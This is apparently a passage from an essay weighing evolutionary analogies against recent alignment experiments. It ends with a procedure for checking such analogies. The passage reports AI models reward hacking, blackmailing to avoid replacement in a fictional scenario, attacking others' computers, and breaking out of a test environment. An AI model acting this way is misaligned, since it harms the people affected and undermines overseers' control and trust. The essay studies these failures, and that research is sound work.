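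It isn't clear why cheating spread into general misconduct in 2025 but stayed in graded tasks in 2026. The experiments used different models and different amounts of training, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. Astral Codex Ten reports that the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist suggested that habits such as a clickbait style of writing spread from graded tasks to everyday use, while elaborate plans appear only where they achieve something. On that theory, a model asked for a recipe shouldn't be expected to break into a website. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought it also matters whether an automatic program or a looser set of written criteria does the grading. A model can fool a program outright but can only flatter a grader that uses written criteria, and it may treat people more like the second kind of grader.

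Cheating also spreads differently in different models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, after training on some ways of cheating at coding problems, cheated more often in ways they had not been trained on, whether or not anyone asked them to. The argument from evolution is supposed to apply to every optimised system, so it would have to explain such differences by details of the data and the starting model.

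### Rewarding good behaviour

If values generalise broadly, a small amount of well-chosen training should improve behaviour in situations the training didn't cover. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, which OpenAI published in June 2026. They listed fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model invent difficult conversations that call for them in twelve fields, including medicine, law and engineering. They then replaced 5 percent of a model's usual reinforcement learning with these conversations and rewarded the model for showing the intended trait. A comparison model received the same amount of training without these conversations.

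The model with the extra conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests that others had designed for other purposes. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then limited the training conversations to health. A model rewarded for good behaviour in these conversations improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On a test of cheating at impossible coding tasks, its score for good conduct rose from 0.136 to 0.400. When they instead rewarded a model for general helpfulness, using the same varied conversations as before, it did not improve significantly on any of the tests they checked. The improvement therefore came from what the developers rewarded, not from the topics of the conversations.

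This is the clearest result in favour of the rival view. The evolutionary story gives no reason to expect it, since rewarding a squirrel for hiding nuts doesn't make it prudent about other things, such as predators.

It is harder to say what the model learned. A reward-seeker that had learned that graders like honesty would also do well on 44 of 53 tests, because those tests are graded too. The health experiment makes this explanation less natural, since the model would have to infer from medical conversations what a grader of computer code wants. It's still possible, and Højmark and colleagues warn that scores on such tests can't distinguish robustly good models from competent reward-seekers. Applying their method to Jagadeesh's models could show whether the models stay honest once they believe that graders prefer something else.

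Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the training by teaching models to give bad medical advice. The model with the extra conversations gave worse medical advice afterwards, but its score on a general test of misalignment fell by only 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model from before reinforcement learning. They point out that this comparison can't show whether the protection came from the beneficial traits or from the large amount of reinforcement learning in general.

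### Explaining the values first

Unlike natural selection, developers can explain their aims to the systems they produce. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps. A model spec is a document in which a developer describes how a model should behave. After pretraining, the researchers trained models on invented documents that discuss the spec and the reasons for it, and then on examples of the intended behaviour.

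In the simplest experiment, two copies of a small model learned the same preferences from the same conversations, for example that cream cheese is better than Brie. One copy had previously been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After both stages of training, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

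Like the red doors in the maze, the cheese examples fit more than one goal. But here the developers could determine which goal the model learned by telling it beforehand what the examples were for. This seriously weakens the argument that training rewards only behaviour and so leaves motives to chance.

The more important experiment placed models in a fictional company where they learned that they might be replaced and could prevent it by harming someone. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) notes that in 2025 models from several companies sometimes responded to dilemmas like this with blackmail. Li and colleagues trained models only on short conversations that contained no such dilemma.

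| Model | Rate of misconduct before | Examples with written reasoning, no explanation | Explanation, then examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |

Neither the explanations nor the examples alone came close to the combined effect. The advantage of combining them shrank with more data. When Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B many more examples with written reasoning, misconduct fell close to zero without any explanations.

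The researchers also compared a spec that only listed rules with one that also explained them. Models trained on bare rules sometimes twisted a rule to justify harm. In one example from The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, a model treated its own deletion as the kind of irreversible act a rule was meant to prevent. Such reasoning fell from 20 to 2 percent in Qwen2.5-32B when the spec explained its rules, and to 12 percent when it had more detailed rules instead. The Decoder also notes that the study covered one kind of misconduct and didn't test whether the effect survives reinforcement learning.

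### How easily the explanations wear off

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this in larger models in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* and found the effect fragile. In their main set-up, a model chooses one of five ships for a trading voyage, either by following a charter of rules or by picking the cheapest. They trained models on documents about one motive or the other, then on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice.

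In later tests on voyages where the motives conflict, a model that had read about the charter followed it 90 percent of the time. The team then repeated the training but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones in which the cheapest ship was right and the charter's choice was wrong. After this training, the model followed the charter 13 percent of the time, though its answers in conversation still showed knowledge of the charter and stated a preference for rules over profit.

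This is worrying for anyone who relies on explanations to keep a model honest, because real training data contain mistakes. But the 164 examples were the only ones that distinguished the two motives. The other 8,028 fitted both equally well, so following the exceptions was the right way to match the data. The effect also worked in reverse. A model trained on text about profit chose the cheapest ship 92 percent of the time, but only 46 percent of the time when 2 percent of its examples favoured the charter. A few well-chosen examples can therefore correct a bad motive as well as spoil a good one. Hubinger and colleagues had worried that ruling out wrong goals would take an enormous number of situations, but in this simple case it took very few.

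Values also spread less than the OpenAI results might suggest. In another experiment, the examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. Documents about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 percent in one model and from 26 to 37 percent in another. Compliance dropped again when the team removed the documents' stories of models following those two rules and left only descriptions.

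Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. With ordinary training on examples, reading about the charter made a third model 34 points more likely to follow it. When the team instead rewarded correct choices and the model didn't write out its reasoning, the increase was 8 points and the model mostly chose the cheapest ship. Models that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter but then chose the cheapest ship.

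That last result is the closest parallel in these experiments to people who understand genetic fitness and use condoms, because the model could state the value its developers had taught it, but that value did not control its behavior. However, Baines and colleagues caution that AI companies may use better methods than the public ones they tested. Their ships and charter were also fictional, so pretraining had given the model no idea of good conduct to draw on, whereas it covers honesty in medical conversations at length.

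### Does the gap widen with ability?

The human case suggests that a gap between goals and objective can stay hidden until abilities grow. Højmark and colleagues' results are consistent with this: the effect of beliefs about the grader on promise-breaking grew from 16 to 78 points over o3's training. They expect the trend to continue, partly because more capable models have greater situational awareness.

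Released models show a different trend. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that scores for the beneficial traits they measured improved from o3 to GPT-5 and again to GPT-5.5, although openness to correction remained a relative weakness. The two trends don't strictly contradict each other, because the o3 versions in the other trend had no safety training, while the released models had plenty. The trait scores also come from graders that a capable reward-seeking model could please.

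The effect of ability is also hard to separate from the effect of reinforcement learning. The late version of o3 was more capable than the early one, but graders had also rewarded it for longer. If the extra reward caused the change, a developer could increase ability in some other way without widening the gap, and the human example would be a poor guide to what happens when systems become more intelligent. Apollo Research's Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures such training pressures, might help to distinguish these causes.

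Greater ability can make the same motive more harmful, even if the gap in goals doesn't widen. A weak model whose goal is to pass a test may write code that only satisfies the checker. Hacker-Opus had much the same goal and attacked other people's computers to achieve it. Experimenters could separate the effect of ability from that of a wider gap by running Højmark's test on successive released models after all their safety training. If more capable models consistently gave more weight to the grader, that would support the evolutionary prediction, even if the models behaved well in ordinary tests.

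## How evolutionary analogies mislead

Experiments on trained models can now test some of the predictions that people first drew from evolution. But nobody can experiment on systems that don't exist yet, so writers still reason about those from biology. Six errors recur in this reasoning, among both people who fear AI and those who welcome it.

### Treating evolution as an agent with wishes

Biologists often write as if natural selection wanted something, which is usually harmless shorthand. But the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith called this way of thinking "something of a trap", because people who start to picture little agents with plans find it hard to stop. *Agential thinking* (Veit, 2021) defends the warning against Daniel Dennett, who looked for embarrassing examples in Godfrey-Smith's book and found none.

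A commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* noted that the people with the most control over family size have the fewest children, and concluded that "humans defect against evolution's goals as soon as they have the opportunity". But "defect" wrongly implies that people were once on evolution's side. It makes a falling birth rate look like a betrayal, which makes betrayal by AI seem like the natural next step.

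In the essay, Cannell makes the same mistake, but in evolution's favor. He calls evolution "a superhuman optimizer whose designs are subtle, mysterious, and often beyond human comprehension" and credits it with several layers of protection against the failure that Soares describes. But evolution has no foresight, so it can't prepare for a failure that has never happened.

This error can be caught by checking whether the claim still makes sense as a statement about which gene variants left more copies. "Genes for hunger and lust spread because their carriers had more surviving children, and many carriers now have sex without having children" passes this test. "Evolution protected us against misalignment" fails it, but Cannell also makes a narrower claim that passes. He argues that if too many people lost interest in having children, the genes of those who still wanted them would become more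 common.

It can still be useful to describe an *organism* as an agent. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Samir Okasha thinks organisms suit this treatment because their parts work towards one purpose. A vixen may be trying to feed her cubs even though natural selection isn't trying to do anything. AI training differs from evolution because developers have intentions that a system can fail to meet. It is a mistake to infer from this that evolution also had intentions, which organisms failed to meet.

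### Fixing the measure after seeing the result

Whether evolution succeeded with humans depends on the level (gene, person or species), target and time span used to judge it. People can easily choose these to fit the verdict they already want.

Cannell first measures success by something like the number of copies of human genes, and in a footnote dismisses arguments over the exact definition as "irrelevant and uninteresting". When critics objected that selection favours genes that gain share, the defence shifted to counting species as replicators too, and then to "pattern measure", the amount of any pattern that copies itself. Cannell also warns against defining peak fitness as anything but "the species currently smiling from on top a giant heap of utility", so whatever the winning species did counts as success. One critic called this a retcon, a rewriting of the past to fit the present.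 The definition matters because a gene can gain share while shrinking the population that carries it.

Critics of AI can also choose their measure after they know the result. Falling birth rates suggest failure, while population growth since farming began suggests success, so someone who cites only the first has picked a convenient time span. Under *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, another commenter changed the level of analysis instead, arguing that this kind of fitness belongs to genes, which can spread without making people want it. On that view, nothing a person wants could count as a failure. A good test is to ask what result would have led the writer to the opposite verdict. If no result would have, the writer chose the measure to fit the verdict.

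### Assuming that every trait was selected

The dome of St Mark's Cathedral in Venice rests on rounded arches. Wherever two of them meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Artists filled each of the four spandrels with an evangelist and, below him, a man pouring water to represent a biblical river. Any dome set on rounded arches creates spandrels, but the pictures fit these so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces to hold them.

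In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) criticized their fellow biologists for following what they called the adaptationist programme. A biologist divides an animal into traits, invents a use for each one, and treats that use as the reason the trait exists. If the story fails, the biologist invents another. *Tyrannosaurus*, for example, may well have used its tiny front legs for something, such as getting up, but that use may not be why they were tiny. Its ancestors had longer front legs, which may have shrunk as a side effect of growth that enlarged the head and hind limbs.

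Gould and Lewontin's best example is an experiment by David Barash on mountain bluebirds. Barash put a stuffed male near two nests while the resident male was away, once before the female laid eggs and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. The returning males attacked the dummy and their mates the first time and much less later. Barash explained that a male has to guard against rivals only until the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin suggested that the males had simply recognised the dummy, and that Barash could have tested this by first showing it to some males after the eggs were laid. When other researchers tried the experiment on a related species, the males never attacked their mates at all. The researchers then proposed a new story, about a shortage of replacement females, that fitted both results.

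Chance can also prevent a useful trait from spreading. Gould and Lewontin note that a new mutation with a selective advantage $s$ has a probability of only about $2s$ of becoming established, so chance eliminates about 98 out of 100 mutations with a 1 percent advantage. This undermines Cannell's suggestion that evolution didn't make people aim consciously at fitness because that would have been "a stupid failure of a design". The necessary variant may never have arisen, or may have died out by chance.

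Gould and Lewontin still regarded selection as the most important cause of evolution. Their paper was controversial. Queller (1995) parodied its title and criticised its rhetoric in *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*. Their rule that a plausible story needs a test it could fail doesn't depend on whether his criticism was right.

People make the same mistake about AI when they assume that a model does something because training rewarded it. A chatbot may confidently invent an answer because graders liked confident inventions, but Hanada lists two other causes. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text plausibly, and the most plausible continuation of a question is a fluent answer, even when the model doesn't know it. The training text may also contain errors. A fourth possibility is trait hitchhiking, in which the habit spreads because it occurs alongside answers that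 were rewarded for something else.

Testing the model before reinforcement learning is like showing the dummy to a new bluebird. If the model already invented answers at the same rate, the reward didn't produce the habit, although it may have failed to remove it. If the habit grew during reinforcement learning, researchers can retrain with a grader that penalises it, or with one that ignores it, and compare the results. For any behaviour, it is worth asking what else would have produced it and whether anyone has checked.

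### Expecting animal drives without animal pressures

Animals struggle to stay alive and many fight for rank, and some writers infer that powerful AI systems will too. *The Selfish Machine* opens with a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that unless developers program advanced AI correctly, natural selection will favour systems that "prioritize their own survival above all else". In *AI-volution in our sudden, CAImbrian Explosion*, the science fiction writer Brin (2026) expects agents to "evolve by competitive predation, just as organic life did" unless people make AI systems compete under well-defined incentives.

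Predation shaped animals because a fox that caught more rabbits raised more cubs. Conflict would shape AI agents in the same way only if agents that defeated others left more copies as a result. Brin points to tests at Anthropic in which agents set against each other behaved badly. Such tests can show that agents fight, but selection for fighting also requires someone or something to copy the winners. This doesn't happen within an ordinary training run, because gradient descent alters one network without eliminating any rivals.

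Some optimists reverse the inference. Boudry and Friederich describe a 2019 argument by Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun that humans want dominance because they evolved, so there is no reason to expect AI systems, which didn't evolve, to want it. That would follow only if selection were the only source of such behaviour. Boudry and Friederich mention another source but set it aside, which is that being switched off would interfere with almost any goal. A language model may also copy the ambitions of the people whose writing it learned from.

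Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, comes close to the same mistake. He writes that AI systems don't want anything "beyond what has been programmed into them", and that a language model can't really deceive anybody, because in biology a deceiver gains something in survival or reproduction and the model doesn't. His conclusion about deception rests on a definition taken from biology. A model's lack of offspring doesn't help the people it misleads. Something may also be at stake for the model, since a company may keep it longer, or train its successor on its answers, because users liked what it told them.

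Readers replied to Boudry by citing an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One reader called this functional self-preservation. The break-in could equally have been a way of finishing a task, which would be no less dangerous but requires no drive to survive.

There is selection pressure to resist shutdown if systems that resisted it got more reward or were copied more than systems that didn't. If nobody knows whether they did, the only support for the claim is the comparison with animals. Anyone who denies that AI will have a drive to resist shutdown should also explain how they ruled out causes other than selection.

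### Choosing the comparison that gives the wanted answer

AI resembles several things in biology and human life, and each resemblance leads to its own forecast. Suppose someone wants to know whether an AI system will keep accepting correction from people as it becomes more capable.

| Comparison | Forecast | What the forecast relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | No, because its goals part from the training objective as its abilities grow | Training leaves proxies in place |
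| Childhood learning | Often yes, if its rewards and examples taught it to | Training forms values much as upbringing does |
| Breeding | Yes, while people decide which systems get copied | People can see the traits they select |
| Selection in the wild | No, because systems that escape correction leave more copies | Nobody controls the copying |
| Culture | For a time, until its values drift | Nothing holds values fixed |
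| An ecosystem of rivals | Some systems won't, but others restrain them | No system becomes much stronger than the rest |

Matt Ridley, a science writer, prefers the last of these. According to the Rational Optimist Society's *Ridley*, he told a London conference that AI will be "a whole ecosystem of different species", and that viruses and great white sharks never win because other species hem them in. But humans did win, and Boudry and Friederich report that humans and their livestock make up more than 96 percent of the total mass of mammals. Even a balanced ecosystem doesn't protect any particular species. A reader of Robin Hanson's blog made a similar point about AI, arguing that systems trying to wipe out humanity have to succeed only once, while those defending it have to keep winning.

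Hanson prefers an analogy with culture. On Overcoming Bias in September 2026, he argued that culture does more than DNA to set human values, and that those values have changed fast over the past century and a half, as the world economy doubled roughly every twenty years. He says the same drift could make our human descendants hostile to other people, and asks why anyone worries only about AI. This is a fair challenge, but people have more time to respond to drift that takes centuries than to drift that takes a few years. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, also on Overcoming Bias, he argues instead that evolved creatures indulge their descendants and that AI systems are ours. His definition of a descendant is so broad that it includes a pebble knocked along by one you kicked. It's hard to see why the tenderness that animals evolved towards their young should extend that far.

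The breeding comparison can support opposite forecasts. An article on Human Progress stresses that dog breeders "ruthlessly select against aggression". The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, describing a 2026 paper on AI systems that can evolve, expects developers to select for cognitive ability, which may weaken control. Both are right about what they describe, but the forecast depends on what the breeder selects for. For AI, the evidence for that is in what AI companies do, not in dog breeding.

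Several of the comparisons may apply to the same system at different stages. Gradient descent changes its parameters, a company decides whether to release it, and its copies may then adopt behaviors from other agents. A writer who relies on one comparison should be able to explain what forecasts the others would have led to, and which fact about AI ruled them out.

### Repeating a comparison until it becomes a fact

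In the lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists*, Hanada explains inner optimisers and adds, "A famous example is ourselves", citing contraception and our taste for sweet food. The vocabulary comes from the 2019 report by Hubinger and colleagues, which warned in a footnote that the analogy might not survive close scrutiny. The lecture notes omit this warning, and the passage doesn't mention that Sotala and Cannell dispute the claim that humans are misaligned with evolution's objective.

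Hanada's explanation works without the example, but a student could easily think biology has established the point. An example becomes famous through repetition, and people may repeat it because it is vivid.

The hopeful comparison with dogs has spread in a similar way. Boudry and Friederich made it in a philosophy journal, Boudry repeated it in essays for general readers, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* relayed it as a standard scenario. Someone who read it in all these places might think several lines of evidence supported it.

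If a sound argument doubles the odds in favour of a claim, ten independent arguments of that strength multiply the odds by $2^{10}=1024$, but ten retellings of one argument still only double them. Boudry says that the engineer Eric Drexler seems to have reached many of the same conclusions about domestication independently. This is stronger evidence than a retelling, though two people can share a mistaken intuition. Tracing a familiar example back to its first appearance helps show whether anyone has added evidence since.

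### How far Myers's complaint reaches

In *Biology don’t care*, a September 2026 post on the blog Pharyngula, the biologist P. Z. Myers complained that AI advocates in an online conversation were using ideas from evolutionary biology in a "crude, mangled, ignorant way".

Much popular writing about AI uses evolutionary analogies misleadingly. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes the journalist Sigal Samuel's description of people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and "the next step in cosmic evolution". Boudry and Friederich trace such talk back to the novelist Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863 that machines would one day rule the world, and to the outdated belief that natural selection drives life towards perfection. Lewontin gave an example of why evolution need not bring improvement. A mutation that doubles the number of eggs an animal lays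 will spread through a population, but if food is scarce, the extra young die and the animals are no better off. If a predator learns to eat the young, there may be fewer animals than before. Nugen (2025), in *Darwin in the machine*, addresses the related habit of using biological language to present AI systems as separate, autonomous beings or even as a new species.

Myers's complaint has less force against writers who state their claims precisely. Hendrycks tests whether AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, and Boudry and Friederich praise his rigour but reject his conclusion. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares separates the claim about humans from the more doubtful one about AI. Neither argument depends on evolution having wishes or a direction. Both may still be wrong, but a critic has to show that the conditions don't hold or that the inference from humans to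 AI fails, rather than object to the vocabulary.

Ignorance of biology is only part of the problem. The bluebird researchers were biologists, and so are some of the people who now warn that AI will evolve. A writer can describe natural selection accurately and still have no reason to think that AI training works the same way.

### Checking an analogy

A short procedure catches most of these errors. One can apply it, for example, to the claim that models will learn to flatter users, much as humans came to crave sugar.

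1. State the mapping. The taste for sugar stands for the habit of praising users, nutrition for real help, and the ancestral diet for the training conversations.
2. Name the shared mechanism. Both processes strengthen whatever occurs alongside success, and neither can tell a sign of success from the real thing as long as the two coincide.
3. List the differences and pick out those that affect the mechanism. A model has read a great deal about real help, whereas no ancestor knew about nutrition. Developers can also write conversations in which praise does harm, which breaks the coincidence.
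4. Derive a prediction that could fail. Praise should become more common if answers that contain it earn above-average reward, and it shouldn't if they don't. Adding conversations in which praise costs points should reduce it.
5. Check whether the prediction holds without the analogy. It does, because it follows from the way reward changes the probabilities of answers. Soubki and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a model on suggestions that were often right.

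After the fifth step nobody needs to mention sugar again, and a dispute about human diets can't affect the prediction.

The claim that an AI's goals will diverge from its training objective as its abilities grow does worse. Its defenders can state a mapping, but the second step is in dispute because they disagree with Pope about the mechanism behind the human jump in ability. The claim makes a testable prediction at the fourth step, since researchers could measure whether successive models give more weight to what their graders want. Until someone does that across enough models, much of the support comes from the human case, so anyone who relies on the claim has to defend the comparison with humans as evidence.
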